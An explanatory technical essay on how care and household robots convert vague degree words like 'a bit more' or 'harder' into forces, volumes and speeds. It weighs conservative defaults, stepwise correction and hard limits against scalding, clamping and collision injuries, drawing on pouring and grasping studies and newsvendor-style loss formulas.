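# Conservative defaults and hard limits for robots that may misread words of degree

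## How a word of degree becomes a motion, and how a wrong number injures

People often instruct robots using degree terms, which are words such as "a bit", "gently", "faster" and "harder" that set an amount or a manner without a number. To act on a degree term, the robot's software must choose a number for a volume, force, speed or duration, and that number is the magnitude. A misreading is a gap between the magnitude the speaker wanted and the one the software chose. Overshoot is the amount by which the delivered magnitude exceeds the intended one. Often neither matters much, since the speaker can correct the robot, but they matter when the robot is handling something hot, pressing on a person or moving close to one.

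For example, a home robot might be standing at a table with a pot of hot tea when someone with a half-full cup asks it for "a bit more". Or a care robot might be washing an older woman's forearm with a cloth when she asks it to press "harder". The first robot has to choose a volume and the second a force. Neither speaker gives a number, and probably neither has one in mind.

### From the utterance to the contact

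The path from such a request to an injury has four stages. A speech recogniser turns the utterance into text. A model turns the text into a magnitude. A controller, which is a fast inner loop, drives the motors toward that magnitude. Finally, the cloth touches skin, or the tea lands in the cup, on the table or in somebody's lap.

Designers have built the second stage in several ways, and the simplest is a multiplier. *Bidirectional Human-Robot Communication for Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes BRIDGE, a speech interface for care robots in which a plain request for more force doubles the force the robot had planned. The same request turns a plan of 5 newtons into 10 and a plan of 15 into 30 (a newton is roughly the weight of a small apple), so the danger depends heavily on the force originally planned.

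Kato, Kiyokawa and colleagues (2026), in *Replanning Human–Robot Collaborative Tasks with Vision–Language Models via Semantic and Physical Dual–Correction*, tested another way of turning such words into motion, as a side experiment in a study of assembly robots. They gave a vision-language model, which takes images and text together, the allowed ranges for a gripper's opening width and grasping force, and let it adjust both from a baseline. For "hold it lightly" the model lowered the force. For "hold it firmly" it raised both the force and the width, though a wider opening would by itself loosen the grip. "Loosen it slightly" and "tighten it a little" produced smaller changes. The force moved in the right direction each time, but they call the experiment preliminary and give no figures. The result is some evidence that a model can put such words in order, but not that the values it picks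 are safe.

Next, the controller typically uses one of two methods for contact with a person. Under impedance control, the arm behaves like a spring, pushing harder the further something moves it from its target. Under admittance control, the robot measures the contact force and shifts its position until the force is right. In the tea example, the controller must tilt the pot and, with more difficulty, tilt it back at the right time.

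### The stiffness gain behind "gently" and "firmly"

*Tacinf* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a set of open-source tools for grippers with touch sensors and documents every step from an adverb to a force in newtons. Its training data show how a word is first assigned a force.

Their simulated gripper has two fingers and a controller that acts like a spring with a damper. The controller commands the fingers to close to a width slightly narrower than the object. The object is in the way, so the fingers stop short and the spring keeps squeezing. Once everything is still, the grip force is approximately

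F ≈ K × δ

where δ is the distance between the width the fingers reached and the narrower width the controller asked for, and K is the stiffness gain, in newtons per metre. A second gain, for damping, governs the brief knock at first contact, which also grows with closing speed.

Wu and colleagues replayed the same recorded motions with K at 2,000, 500 and 200. With δ at one centimetre, those settings would give 20, 5 and 2 newtons. They then added "firmly" or "tightly" to the instructions for the stiffest setting and "gently" or "softly" to those for the weaker ones. They trained a policy (the learned program that maps sensor readings and instructions to actions) on the resulting data. The policy predicts a target force for each fingertip rather than adjusting the stiffness gain, and a feedback loop opens or closes the fingers to reach that force.

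When the gentle examples came from the weakest gain setting, the policy gripped with an average of 32.4 newtons for "firmly" and 3.7 for "gently". When they came from the middle setting, "gently" gave 8.5. The difference came from the researchers' choice of gain, since the English word doesn't specify a force. A third version of the data recorded only whether the gripper was open or closed, and with that version the adverb had almost no effect (35.8 newtons for "firmly" and 34.6 for "gently"). That policy still put the groceries in the basket about 86 per cent of the time with either word, so a test that counted only completed tasks would have missed the problem.

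Results were worse for words outside the training data. "Lightly" produced 14.5 newtons and "forcefully" 18.1. Someone who says "lightly" where the training data had "gently" gets about four times the force, and only a fifth less than someone who says "forcefully". The highest forces during the grasp show the same jump, from 11.4 newtons for "gently" to 40.8 for "lightly". *Tabero* (2026), an earlier paper on the same benchmark, also reports the 14.5 and 18.1 newton figures and describes them as intermediate forces that align with the words' meanings. Their order is right, but Wu and colleagues say that the test does not calibrate absolute force. That may be acceptable for a carton of juice. If the care robot had the same gap in its vocabulary, how hard it pressed would depend on which synonym the woman chose, and she would get no warning.

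### Three faults that look alike

Suppose the tea runs over the rim. A bystander sees the same puddle whichever of three things went wrong.

The software may have misread the word, choosing 120 millilitres where the person wanted 40. Tabach (2026), in *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?*, tested this step without a robot. He asked a language model, Claude Haiku, to raise the share of a team's working time spent on one activity, and varied only the degree term and the starting share over 6,620 runs. When a request contained an exact number, the model passed it on correctly, so the rest of the variation came from how the model turned words into numbers. With no starting share in the prompt, "slightly", "marginally", "somewhat" and "mildly" all typically gave 50 per cent, while "moderately" gave 45 and "drastically" gave 70.

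Once the prompt stated the starting share, that figure mattered far more than the word. From a start of 75 per cent, all ten degree terms led to a typical answer of 80. From 89 per cent, "dramatically" produced no action in 29 of 30 runs, while "drastically" usually pushed the share up to about 91. A pouring robot that worked this way would respond mostly to how full the cup was. That is sensible near the rim, but it gives the person little control through their choice of word. Tabach's evidence is narrow because it covers one model, one office-like task and only increases, with no human comparison. People may blur "slightly" and "somewhat" too. Kato and colleagues point to a deeper difficulty. Instructions like "a little more to the left" have no numerical right answer, so often the only way to establish a misreading is to ask the speaker.

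Alternatively, the software chose the right number and the robot delivered it badly, which happens easily with pouring. As *FlowVLA* (2026) explains, liquid keeps flowing while the robot turns the container upright, so the robot has to start turning it back before the cup holds the requested amount. That moment is hard to judge without a scale, because the camera image and the arm's pose hardly change during a steady pour. *Visual Closed-Loop Control for Pouring Liquids* (2016) addressed this by identifying the liquid in each camera image, estimating the volume in the target container and sending the estimate to the controller. *Robot Gaining Accurate Pouring Skills through Self-Supervised Learning and Generalization* (2020) reports that a system combining vision with weight had brought the error below 5 millilitres. If one person's "a bit more" is 20 millilitres and another's is 60, a robot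 that accurate will pour the wrong amount mainly because it misread the phrase.

Force is harder to deliver accurately. Wu and colleagues ran the same policies in simulation and on a real arm. With one policy, "gently" produced 9.0 newtons on a drink carton in simulation and 13.2 on the robot, nearly 50% too much if the simulated value is the intended one. With a packet of cookies, "firmly" fell from 24.5 newtons in simulation to 6.9 on the robot, barely above the 6.3 that "gently" produced. The real sensors have errors too, so the exact figures are somewhat uncertain, but each pair used the same word and policy. On humanoids, the mismatch can involve the whole body. Jia, Jin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Before the Body Moves* that when a motion generated from language does not fit the robot's current balance or momentum, the controller has to give up either accuracy or stability.

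Automatic checks do not always distinguish a successful movement from a failed one. Kato and colleagues had a second model compare camera images from before and after each movement to check whether the robot had done what the person asked. Over 100 simulated adjustments with their main model, the success rate was 94 per cent without checks and 72 per cent with the full set, because the image check kept classifying successful movements as failures. If someone asked for "a bit more" tea, this kind of error could lead the robot to pour again after it had already added the right amount.

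In the remaining case, the person asks for something harmful, the software interprets the request correctly, and the robot carries it out accurately. The woman may want hard scrubbing on skin that bruises easily, or she may have too little feeling in her arm to notice the pressure. Someone may ask for a full cup of scalding tea and hand it to a small child. Neither a better model of degree terms nor a more accurate controller would prevent these injuries.

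### What each injury depends on

A scald happens when hot liquid heats the skin faster than the skin can shed the heat. It depends on the liquid's temperature, the volume that reaches the body and how long it stays there. The heat the tea can give up is its mass times its heat capacity times the difference between its temperature and the skin's. Doubling the spill doubles the heat available, although a larger spill also spreads and runs off. Wet clothing holds the heat in place. "A bit more" changes only the volume of the tea, since its temperature was set when someone boiled the kettle.

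Crushing requires a body part that cannot move away. If the woman's forearm rests on the arm of a chair, the robot can keep pressing it against the wood. This is clamping, which engineers class as quasi-static contact. The danger depends on the force the robot sustains and on the pressure, which is that force divided by the area it acts on. Thirty newtons produces 5 kilopascals through a folded cloth of 60 square centimetres, but 300 kilopascals through a tool edge of one square centimetre. "Harder" acts on the force directly, but a cloth that slips off the tool also raises the pressure, even though the number the software chose stays the same.

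In a collision, known as transient contact, the robot strikes a body part briefly and the body part can recoil. The severity depends on the arm's speed and its moving mass, which includes anything the robot is carrying, such as a full teapot. The arm's energy is half that mass times the square of its speed, so doubling the mass doubles the energy and doubling the speed quadruples it. Under BRIDGE's default, a plain "go faster" doubles the planned speed and so quadruples the energy, unless a speed limit prevents it.

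None of the studies cited here reports an injury traced to a misread degree term. They are simulations and small laboratory trials, and none of them surveyed accidents, so such injuries may still have happened. The cause would be hard to establish from an accident report, because telling a misreading from bad execution requires a record of the words, the magnitude the software chose and the magnitude the robot delivered. For now, the concern is based on the physics and on the misreadings that researchers have measured.

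### Where the four positions act

There are four main proposals for keeping a wrong number from hurting someone, and they act at different points on the path.

A conservative default applies at the second stage, where the model picks the magnitude. When the meaning of a word of degree is uncertain, the model chooses the less harmful reading, 30 millilitres of tea rather than 80, and the person can still ask for more.

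A robot can act in small steps, repeatedly pouring or pressing a little, then looking or asking before it continues. These checks can catch bad execution as well as misreading, provided the first step is harmless.

A hard limit is a bound on force, pressure, speed or volume that no instruction or model output can raise. The controller, which sits below the model, enforces it by reducing any larger number to the limit. It does this whatever the cause of the excess, so a hard limit covers all three faults, but only for quantities that the robot can measure and bound.

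The last proposal has a model judge the hazard in context before the controller receives the command. Unlike a fixed number, its judgment could reflect that a child is holding the cup or that the arm is lying against a chair. Only this proposal, of the four, is meant to catch a harmful request whose magnitude looks ordinary, but it relies on much the same kind of software that may have misread the word.

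## Choosing the lower reading when too much is worse than too little

A conservative default makes sense when a robot can correct doing too little but not doing too much. If the robot pours too little tea, it can pour more, and if it presses too lightly on the older woman's forearm, it can press harder on the next stroke. But nobody can undo a scald or a fracture. *Robot Gaining Accurate Pouring Skills through Self-Supervised Learning and Generalization* points out that poured liquid cannot go back into the container, so even a harmless overshoot is permanent.

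Two guesses can be equally likely but carry very different risks. Suppose a person is equally likely to want 30 or 80 millilitres of hot tea. If the robot pours 30 and the person wanted 80, the person has to ask again and wait a few seconds. Pouring 80 when the person wanted 30 puts 50 unwanted millilitres of hot tea into a cup that may already be nearly full.

The default also needs no extra sensor, since it changes only the number the software picks, and it takes effect before the arm moves. The person stays in charge, because someone who asks for exactly 80 millilitres still gets 80. However, "choose the lower reading" doesn't specify how much lower, and taken to its limit, the rule would have the robot pour no tea at all.

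### How low to go

The robot's choice has the same form as the newsvendor problem, which has a standard solution in operations research. A newspaper seller must buy copies in the morning without knowing how many customers will come. Unsold copies are worthless by evening, and every missing copy is a lost sale. Let D be the volume the speaker wanted, which the robot does not know, and q the volume it picks. Each millilitre below D causes a loss of c_u, and each millilitre above D causes a loss of c_o. F(q) is the probability that the speaker wanted q or less.

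Suppose the robot is considering one more millilitre. With probability F(q) the speaker already has enough, and the extra millilitre costs c_o. With probability 1 − F(q) the speaker wanted more, and the extra millilitre saves c_u. Adding it pays as long as c_u × (1 − F(q)) is larger than c_o × F(q). The best choice lies where the two are equal, which gives

F(q) = c_u / (c_u + c_o)

*Confidence-based Optimization for the Newsvendor Problem* (2012) calls this result well known and adds that the answer is unique when F is strictly increasing. *What is the Value of Censored Data?* (2026) proves the result by writing the expected cost as a constant plus (c_u + c_o) times the integral from zero to q of (F minus the fraction on the right). That difference is negative below the chosen point and positive above it, so the cost falls until q reaches that point and then rises.

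The right choice depends only on how bad pouring too much is relative to pouring too little. If they are equally bad, the robot should pour the median, the amount that half of speakers would find too small. As pouring too much gets relatively worse, the robot should choose a lower percentile.

Here is an illustration with invented numbers. Say that the volumes people want when they ask for "a bit of tea" follow a lognormal distribution, which is a bell curve in the logarithm of the volume. It never goes below zero and has a long tail of large requests. Let the median be 60 millilitres and sigma, the spread of the logarithm, be 0.5, so that about two thirds of speakers want between 36 and 99 millilitres. If a millilitre too much is 19 times as bad as a millilitre too little, the fraction is 1/20, and the robot pours the 5th percentile:

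q = 60 × e^(−1.645 × 0.5) ≈ 26 millilitres

With c_u set to 1, the average penalty for that choice is about 46. Pouring the median would raise it to about 188, and almost all of that would come from people who wanted less than 60.

The same calculation for other cost ratios and spreads, again with a median of 60 millilitres, gives these pours:

| Cost of too much, relative to too little | Percentile | Sigma 0.25 | Sigma 0.5 | Sigma 1.0 |
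|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50th | 60 ml | 60 ml | 60 ml |
| 3 | 25th | 51 ml | 43 ml | 31 ml |
| 19 | 5th | 40 ml | 26 ml | 12 ml |
| 99 | 1st | 34 ml | 19 ml | 6 ml |

Raising the penalty for overshoot relative to undershoot about fivefold, from 19 to 99, lowers the middle pour only from 26 millilitres to 19. Doubling the spread, from 0.5 to 1.0, more than halves it. A designer who can only guess the relative penalty may therefore still get a usable answer, but guessing the spread is riskier.

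The method also assumes that the doubt is about amount. *Uncertainty, Vagueness, and Ambiguity in Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) separates vagueness, where a word has no clear boundary, from ambiguity, where an expression has two or more meanings. The distribution F describes vagueness. If the robot does not know whether "a bit more" refers to the tea or the milk, pouring a small amount does little to help, because it may still pour the wrong one.

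### Steep harm and sudden harm

Under the fractile rule, the fiftieth excess millilitre counts as much as the first. That is reasonable when the excess is only a nuisance, such as tea that somebody has to leave in the cup. The rule is less suitable for pressure on a bruised arm, because the tenth excess newton probably hurts more than the first.

For harm that grows steeply there is the LINEX loss, which Hal Varian proposed in 1975 and Arnold Zellner analysed in 1986. The name refers to a cost that is roughly linear on one side and exponential on the other. In the form that *A bayesian wavelet shrinkage rule under LINEX loss function* (2023) uses, with the symbols changed to match those above, it is

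L = b × [e^(a(q − D)) − a(q − D) − 1]

A positive value of a penalizes overshoot more than undershoot, and b only scales the penalty. With a and b both at 1, the penalty is 49.6 for choosing four units too much and 3.0 for choosing four too little. Lowering a to 0.8 reduces the penalty for the same overshoot to 20.3, so the result is sensitive to a number that few people could choose by intuition.

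To find the best q, one sets the derivative of the average loss to zero, which gives q = −(1/a) × ln E[e^(−aD)], where E stands for the average over everything the speaker might have wanted. If D follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, this simplifies to

q = μ − aσ²/2

Suppose the care robot's software estimates that "harder" means 12 newtons on average, with a standard deviation of 3, and that *a* is 0.5 per newton. The robot should press with 9.75 newtons. If the standard deviation is 6, the answer drops to 3 newtons, because doubling the standard deviation quadruples the reduction. At a standard deviation of 8, the formula gives minus 4 newtons, which is meaningless for pressing. This happens because the normal distribution gives some probability to people wanting negative force. The general expression still works with a distribution that stays above zero,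 and *Incorporating Asymmetric Loss for Real Estate Prediction with Area-level Spatial Data* (2024) notes that software can approximate it by averaging over many random draws.

A robot that follows either formula will consistently give less than the average speaker wants, but that need not be a fault. Zellner made the same point about economic forecasts in *Biased Predictors, Rationality and the Evaluation of Forecasts*. When errors in one direction are worse than errors in the other, the optimal forecast is often biased, so a biased forecast does not show that the forecaster is irrational. Average absolute error, the usual score in pouring research, is therefore a poor test of a conservative default, because it treats 20 millilitres too little the same as 20 too much.

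A more serious limitation is that both formulas measure harm by the distance between what the robot does and what the person wanted, while injury to skin and bone depends on the force itself. If the woman really wants 60 newtons of scrubbing on fragile skin, a robot that delivers 60 has made no error by either formula but may still injure her.

No penalty per millilitre describes overfilling a cup well, because nothing bad happens until the tea reaches the brim, and then it runs over the table or into a lap. It is simpler to choose an acceptable probability of overflow and keep the pour small enough that the risk stays below it. This limit applies even when the robot has understood the person perfectly, because the amount it will actually pour and the room left in the cup are still uncertain.

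Suppose a cup has an estimated 100 millilitres of room, the robot's pouring error has a standard deviation of 15 millilitres, and the error in the camera's estimate of the room has a standard deviation of 10. If the errors are independent and normal, their combined standard deviation is √(15² + 10²), or about 18 millilitres. To keep the chance of an overflow at 1 per cent, the robot must aim no higher than 100 − 2.33 × 18, or about 58 millilitres. It would compare this limit with the amount given by the fractile rule and pour the smaller of the two. The limit would not affect a 26-millilitre pour into this cup, but with only 50 millilitres of room it would fall to about 8.

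Maldonado, Krumme and colleagues (2025), in *Robot Pouring*, used a probability bound of this kind in simulation. When a simulated robot spilled, their program worked out how the probability of spilling would change with one feature of the task, such as how full a container was. It then chose the value closest to the original that kept this probability at or below a preset threshold. Their examples use thresholds of 0.2 and 0.5, and their evaluation uses 0.1. A one-in-ten chance of spilling may be acceptable for simulated particles, but pouring near-boiling tea would need a much lower threshold, and someone would have to show that the model's probabilities are reliable at that level.

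### The price of adding more later

Unlike the newspaper seller, who cannot get more copies from the printer at noon, the robot can add more tea later if it pours too little. Economists call this ability to add more after seeing the result an option. It is valuable because the person can respond to the first pour before the robot commits to the rest. The downside of pouring too little is then mostly the trouble of asking again, whether the cup is 5 millilitres short or 50.

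In the tea example, 95 of every 100 speakers want more than 26 millilitres, so nearly everyone has to ask again. If a speaker says only "more", the robot learns only that they want more than 26. Applying the 5th-percentile rule to the remaining possibilities brings the total to 31 millilitres, and then to 35. It would take 14 pours to pass the median of 60. Each overshoot would be tiny, since no pour after the first exceeds about 5 millilitres, but few people would put up with asking so many times. A sensible design either adds a fixed penalty for every extra request, which makes the first pour larger, or uses the person's replies to decide how large each top-up should be.

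*Uncertainty-aware Planning with Inaccurate Models for Robotized Liquid Handling* (Faroni, Odesco and colleagues, 2025) reports a more encouraging result from an experiment on delivery errors. A robot arm poured dyed water from a wine bottle, and a camera read the level only between pours. An attempt succeeded if the final level was within 2.5 percentage points of the target, measured as a share of the full container. The researchers deliberately gave the robot a poor model of pouring, built from 5 to 40 example pours.

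Every planner in the test gave no credit to plans that it predicted would overfill the container, and more credit to plans with fewer pours. The ordinary planner still succeeded in only 60 to 80 per cent of attempts, depending on the number of examples. The illustrated failure is an overfilled container, which the planner had wrongly predicted it would avoid. One of the cautious planners assumed that each pour would add more than the model predicted, by a margin that grew with the model's uncertainty. Another favoured pours whose effect the model could predict well. These two succeeded in 93 to 100 per cent of attempts. They averaged between 1.7 and 2.85 pours, against 1.2 to 1.8 for the ordinary planner, a difference of at most about one and two-thirds pours.

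The target in that experiment was an exact level, so the results show that caution helps with bad execution, but not whether it helps with misread words. Faroni and colleagues also warn that overestimating an action's effect is reliably cautious only in simple problems with one quantity, such as a liquid level. Wiping an arm involves force, speed, angle and the area of the cloth, and lowering one can make another worse. For example, wiping more slowly at the same force keeps pressure on each patch of skin for longer.

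None of these studies measured annoyance, which may matter more than the seconds lost. People who find that the robot always pours too little may start saying "a lot" when they want a moderate amount. The robot's distribution for "a lot" would then be wrong for them, and wrong in a different way for a visitor who means it literally.

Caution can also slow the robot's learning. If it pours 26 millilitres and the person says nothing, they may have wanted that amount, or they may not have thought it worth asking again. Shops have the same problem when they sell out, because their records show sales but not the customers who left without buying. *What is the Value of Censored Data?* deals with ordering decisions based on such records. A robot that treats silence as satisfaction would gradually conclude that people want very little tea. In some tasks, too little is itself harmful, and the formula's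 penalties for too much and too little have to be swapped.

### Stopping before the cup holds enough

Pouring robots already have to handle a small version of this asymmetry. Liquid keeps flowing while the robot tilts the container back, so the controller has to predict how much more will come out and allow for it.

Hu, Gillespie and colleagues (2024), in *RoboCAP*, did this with a gripper whose fingers carry electrodes. The electrodes detect changes in electrical capacitance as the contents of the container move, even through an opaque wall, and a neural network converts the readings into the weight poured so far. To measure the remainder, the researchers ran 24 extra pours for each substance, three at every target from 30 to 100 grams in steps of 10. In these pours the robot turned back only when its estimate reached the target, and the researchers recorded how much more arrived. They fitted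 a quadratic curve to the results, and from then on the robot used a simple subtraction:

stop weight = target weight − predicted overpour

The researchers tested the controller on water, vinegar, oil, rice and lentils, with ten pours at each of four targets between 50 and 125 grams. The average error was 3.2 grams, although another passage of the paper gives 2.3. The average was below 3 grams for each of the three liquids. A program trained to imitate successful demonstrations from the same sensor readings missed by 23.9 grams on average. But the conditions were favourable. The robot always poured from the same kind of plastic container, filled with 150 grams at the start and tilted at a fixed speed, and the researchers told it which substance it was pouring.

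Other learned systems have reached similar accuracy under similarly controlled conditions. *Play to the Score* (2024), which combines several senses in one policy, reports average errors between 1.6 and 6.5 grams across four pouring settings. The recurrent network in *Robot Gaining Accurate Pouring Skills through Self-Supervised Learning and Generalization* learned from 284 human pours when to tilt the container back. It missed by 3.7 millilitres on average with a cup from its training set, compared with 12.4 for four people pouring from the same cup with a live volume display. With an unfamiliar wine bottle, the robot's average error rose to 51 millilitres. Practice with the new bottle reduced the error, but a robot serving at a table would have given people the less accurate early pours.

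*FlowVLA* attempts a harder task, in which the robot also has to find, grasp and put down a coffee pot and has no scale to consult. It estimates the mass already poured, predicts how much will still flow during the return, and turns back when the sum reaches the request. The researchers compared three ways of deciding when to turn back, using the same motion policy and the same mass estimator:

| When the robot turns back | Average error | Average overshoot |
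|---|---|---|
| Estimated mass reaches the target | 19.1 g | 6.9 g |
| Estimated mass plus 0.2 seconds of current flow reaches it | 15.8 g | 2.7 g |
| Estimated mass plus a learned prediction reaches it | 13.1 g | 2.7 g |

The crude allowance for 0.2 seconds of flow reduced the average overshoot as much as the learned prediction did, but the learned prediction was more consistent. Of all attempts, including those in which the robot failed to grasp the pot, 53.7 per cent ended with the task complete and the amount within 10 per cent of the request. A separate model for a kettle with a wide opening did worse, and pouring too much from a kettle is more dangerous because the water is often very hot. The average error was 35 grams on a 200-gram pour and 51 grams on a 400-gram pour, since the water comes out faster and small errors in timing matter more.

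All these controllers aim at the target. They correct for predictable overshoot, but the remaining errors can fall on either side. To make early stopping conservative, a designer has to subtract a further margin from the target. At a target of 100 grams, *FlowVLA* has an average error of 7 grams. If those errors are normally distributed and centred on the target, keeping the chance of overshoot at 5 per cent requires a margin of about 14 grams, so the robot should aim for 86 grams. If the error were just as large in the earlier example of a 26-millilitre pour, the margin would be more than half the pour.

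### Where the costs and the distribution come from

To use the formulas, someone has to state how much worse too much is than too little and supply the distribution of what speakers want. Neither input exists yet for household robots.

A robot's scoring rule weighs too much against too little even if its designers never state how bad each error is. *Vision-based robot manipulation of transparent liquid containers in a laboratory setting* (Schober, Güldenring and colleagues, 2024) describes a robot that handles cell cultures by picking the best match from 6,805 simulated pours. Its score adds the difference between the poured and requested volumes, in either direction, to the volume spilled and any mismatch in the starting volume. A millilitre spilled on the bench therefore counts the same as a millilitre missing from the flask. This may be reasonable for cell cultures, but in a robot that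 serves tea, the same score would treat spilling hot tea as no worse than underfilling the cup by the same amount. The LINEX literature offers little help in setting these weights, and *Incorporating Asymmetric Loss for Real Estate Prediction with Area-level Spatial Data* describes the choice of the asymmetry parameter as still under discussion.

A language model given a description of the situation and left to weigh the two errors itself may not lower its choice enough when too much is worse. *Large Language Newsvendor* (2025) tested models on the newspaper seller's problem under two sets of costs. The best order was 225 units when running out was the costlier mistake and 75 when leftovers were. GPT-4's average order fell only from 182 to 175. People did better, going from 177 to 134, but they also ordered far too much in the second case. In that case GPT-4o ordered 169 and a small LLaMA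 model 158, both more than twice the optimum.

*AIM-Bench* (2025), which tests language-model agents on the same problem, describes a well-known way people make such errors. They start from average or recent demand and adjust too little. A pouring robot that did the same would start from a typical serving and barely lower it for a scalding drink. The models tested in *Large Language Newsvendor* are now old, and current ones may do better. Still, once the costs and the distribution are known, ordinary code can compute the fractile exactly, so there is little reason to leave that step to a model.

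The distribution is harder to obtain. A designer could ask a language model for a range that almost certainly contains the volume the speaker wanted. Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Overconfident*, tested such ranges on rough estimation questions with known answers. When several models were asked for ranges that would contain the true answer 99 per cent of the time, their ranges contained it only 65 per cent of the time on average. The researchers suggest that models behave as if they sampled from their own distribution with its tails cut off. A conservative default needs those tails, because the 5th percentile depends on what unusual speakers mean.

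Overconfidence of this kind can undo the protection without any visible sign. Suppose the software has the right median for "a bit of tea", 60 millilitres, but uses a sigma of 0.2 when the true value is 0.5. Its 5th percentile is then 43 millilitres. That is too much for about one speaker in four, rather than the one in twenty the software calculated.

One remedy is conformal prediction, which checks a model's ranges against past cases with known answers and widens them until they contain the right answer as often as intended. Epstein and colleagues used it to raise observed coverage to 99 per cent. *QuantSightBench* (2026) notes that the method can guarantee coverage for continuous quantities, but that it only adjusts an existing predictor's output, so the underlying model is no better calibrated than before. For degree terms, the method would need a record of what people wanted when they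 said "a bit" or "firmly", ideally from the same household. The guarantee is also an average over cases like those in the record, so the ranges could miss the right value every time for one person with unusually fragile skin.

Reading the uncertainty from inside the model does not solve the problem either. *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression* (2026) shows that a small add-on program can predict, from a language model's internal activity, how widely the model's numerical answers will vary. The predicted ranges contained close to the intended share of the model's own answers, so they are a good measure of its consistency. But Tabach's model was very consistent when it gave the same typical answer to all ten degree terms, and that consistency was no guide to what a speaker would have wanted.

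The most dangerous case is a distribution centred on the wrong amount. Software that learned about tea from descriptions of large mugs might put the median for "a bit" at 200 millilitres, with sigma still at 0.5. Applying the cautious rule correctly, it would take the 5th percentile and pour 88 millilitres. If the true median is 60, 78 per cent of speakers wanted less than that. The cost ratio and the arithmetic are both correct, and raising the ratio from 19 to 99 would still leave the pour at about 62 millilitres, above the true median.

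## Acting in small steps and checking with the person

A robot that misreads "a bit" can still pour the right amount if someone stops it in time. A person asking for tea may not have a number in mind, but they can usually tell when the cup holds enough. The robot can pour a little, pause, and let them say whether to go on. It doesn't need a record of what speakers mean by "a bit" or an estimate of how much worse it is to pour too much than too little.

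### How far a step or a delay can overshoot

Suppose the robot pours in steps of 10 millilitres and the person wants 45. At the fourth pause the cup holds 40, so they ask for more. At the fifth it holds 50, and they tell the robot to stop. Since the cup held too little one step earlier, the overshoot cannot exceed one step, or 10 millilitres. If the arm sometimes pours up to 3 millilitres too much in a step, the bound rises to 13. Errors in earlier steps do not add to it, because the person has already seen their effect.

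Smaller steps tighten the bound but need more pauses. A 60-millilitre serving takes six steps of 10 millilitres or twelve of 5. With a three-second pause for each step, the pauses total 18 or 36 seconds, respectively.

If the robot pours continuously until someone stops it, the bound is different:

overshoot = r × d + v

Here r is the flow rate, d is the delay between when the cup holds enough and when the robot starts to stop, and v is the liquid still in the air or running from the spout. At 30 millilitres a second and a one-second delay, the first term alone is 30 millilitres.

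One second is optimistic for a spoken correction, because the person has to notice the level and speak, and the software then has to transcribe and interpret the words. With a delay of 2.5 seconds, the same flow adds 75 millilitres. To keep the first term to 10 millilitres or less, the robot would have to pour no faster than 4 millilitres a second, and a 60-millilitre serving would take at least 15 seconds. A stop button would probably remove much of the delay.

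The formula also works for force and movement. If the care robot raises its force by 2 newtons a second, a delay of 2.5 seconds adds 5 newtons. An arm moving at 0.1 metres a second travels 25 centimetres in that time.

Neither bound makes the first step safe. A 10-millilitre step overfills a cup with room for only 5 millilitres, and a first press can hurt the person before they have said anything, so the method still needs a low starting value.

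### A care robot that takes spoken corrections

Wang and colleagues' study of BRIDGE, a speech interface for care robots, is a useful test of spoken correction because older people tried the system on their own bodies. The 18 participants, aged 74 to 90, came from an independent living community, and only two had any experience with autonomous robots.

A mobile robot with one arm did three tasks. It scratched each participant's forearm, starting near the wrist, and the participant had to direct it to a marked spot higher up. It fed them applesauce, slowly at first so that they would want to speed it up. It also wiped the forearm four times with a dry washcloth, and participants could adjust the pressure.

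The robot keeps moving while the person talks. When they finish, a speech service sends the whole sentence to the robot, which pauses while a language model, GPT-4.1, chooses a multiplier. A plain "harder" or "faster" doubles the value and a plain "slower" halves it. For words such as "slightly" or "much", the model can choose another factor, up to about three. The robot then resumes along the changed path and describes the change in one sentence. The pause averaged 1.7 seconds, including 1.3 for the model. Changes accumulate from one request to the next, and a fixed cap limits the robot's hand to 0.1 metres a second.

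Unlike a robot that works in steps, this one keeps moving until somebody has finished speaking, so how far it overshoots depends on the delay, including the time it takes to say the sentence. At the speed cap, the hand would travel 20 centimetres during a two-second request.

Participants successfully brought the scratching tool to the target and, on average, raised the feeding speed to three or four times its starting value. After also trying a version that changed its motion without answering, all 18 preferred the one that spoke. They liked the model's clarifying questions, which followed 17 per cent of utterances. They were less sure about the spoken confirmations, which one person found reassuring at first but thought could become annoying over time.

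Most people watched before correcting anything, then made frequent changes when the task was roughly 15 to 30 per cent complete. If the starting force had been too high, it would have acted on them while they were still watching.

The prompt, which the appendix prints in full, also limits what counts as a correction. The model may order the robot to stop only if the person explicitly says "stop". If the person says "This doesn't feel good", the model asks an open question about what is wrong. But the prompt lists "I'm sore", along with "I'm happy today", as an example of a remark to ignore, even though it may be the most important thing a person says to a robot that rubs skin.

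### Why a limit on each request does not limit the total

Limiting each request to a threefold increase does not limit the total increase over several requests. If the robot starts at force F and each request multiplies the force by k, the force after n requests is F × kⁿ. Starting from 5 newtons, four threefold increases give 15, 45, 135 and 405 newtons, while four doublings reach 80 newtons.

| Each request | After 1 | After 2 | After 3 | After 4 |
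|---|---|---|---|---|
| adds 2 newtons | 7 N | 9 N | 11 N | 13 N |
| multiplies by 1.2 | 6 N | 7.2 N | 8.6 N | 10.4 N |
| multiplies by 2 | 10 N | 20 N | 40 N | 80 N |
| multiplies by 3 | 15 N | 45 N | 135 N | 405 N |

The overshoot is still at most one step, but the steps grow. Suppose the older woman wants 11 newtons and the robot is pressing with 10. She says only "harder", and the robot doubles the force to 20. If each step multiplies the force by k and she wants D newtons, the overshoot can approach (k − 1) × D newtons, which is D with doubling and 2D with tripling.

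The model in BRIDGE is unlikely to detect this. Its input lists the body part nearest to each point of the planned motion but leaves out the forces and speeds, so it chooses a multiplier without access to the number being multiplied. The input also includes only the most recent exchange, so a fourth "harder" looks much like a second.

Neither the paper nor its appendix gives an absolute limit on force, although the paper gives one for speed. The threefold limit is also loose, because the prompt only instructs the model to keep the largest increase "around 3.0", and Wang and colleagues describe no separate check on the number it returns. A single request can also change the force both for the whole motion and near one body part. The system applies the two changes together, so if they multiply, the force near that body part could rise ninefold.

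None of this shows that a participant was in danger. The paper reports no injuries. The arm in the study may not be strong enough to produce the later values in the table, but a stronger arm following the same rule could.

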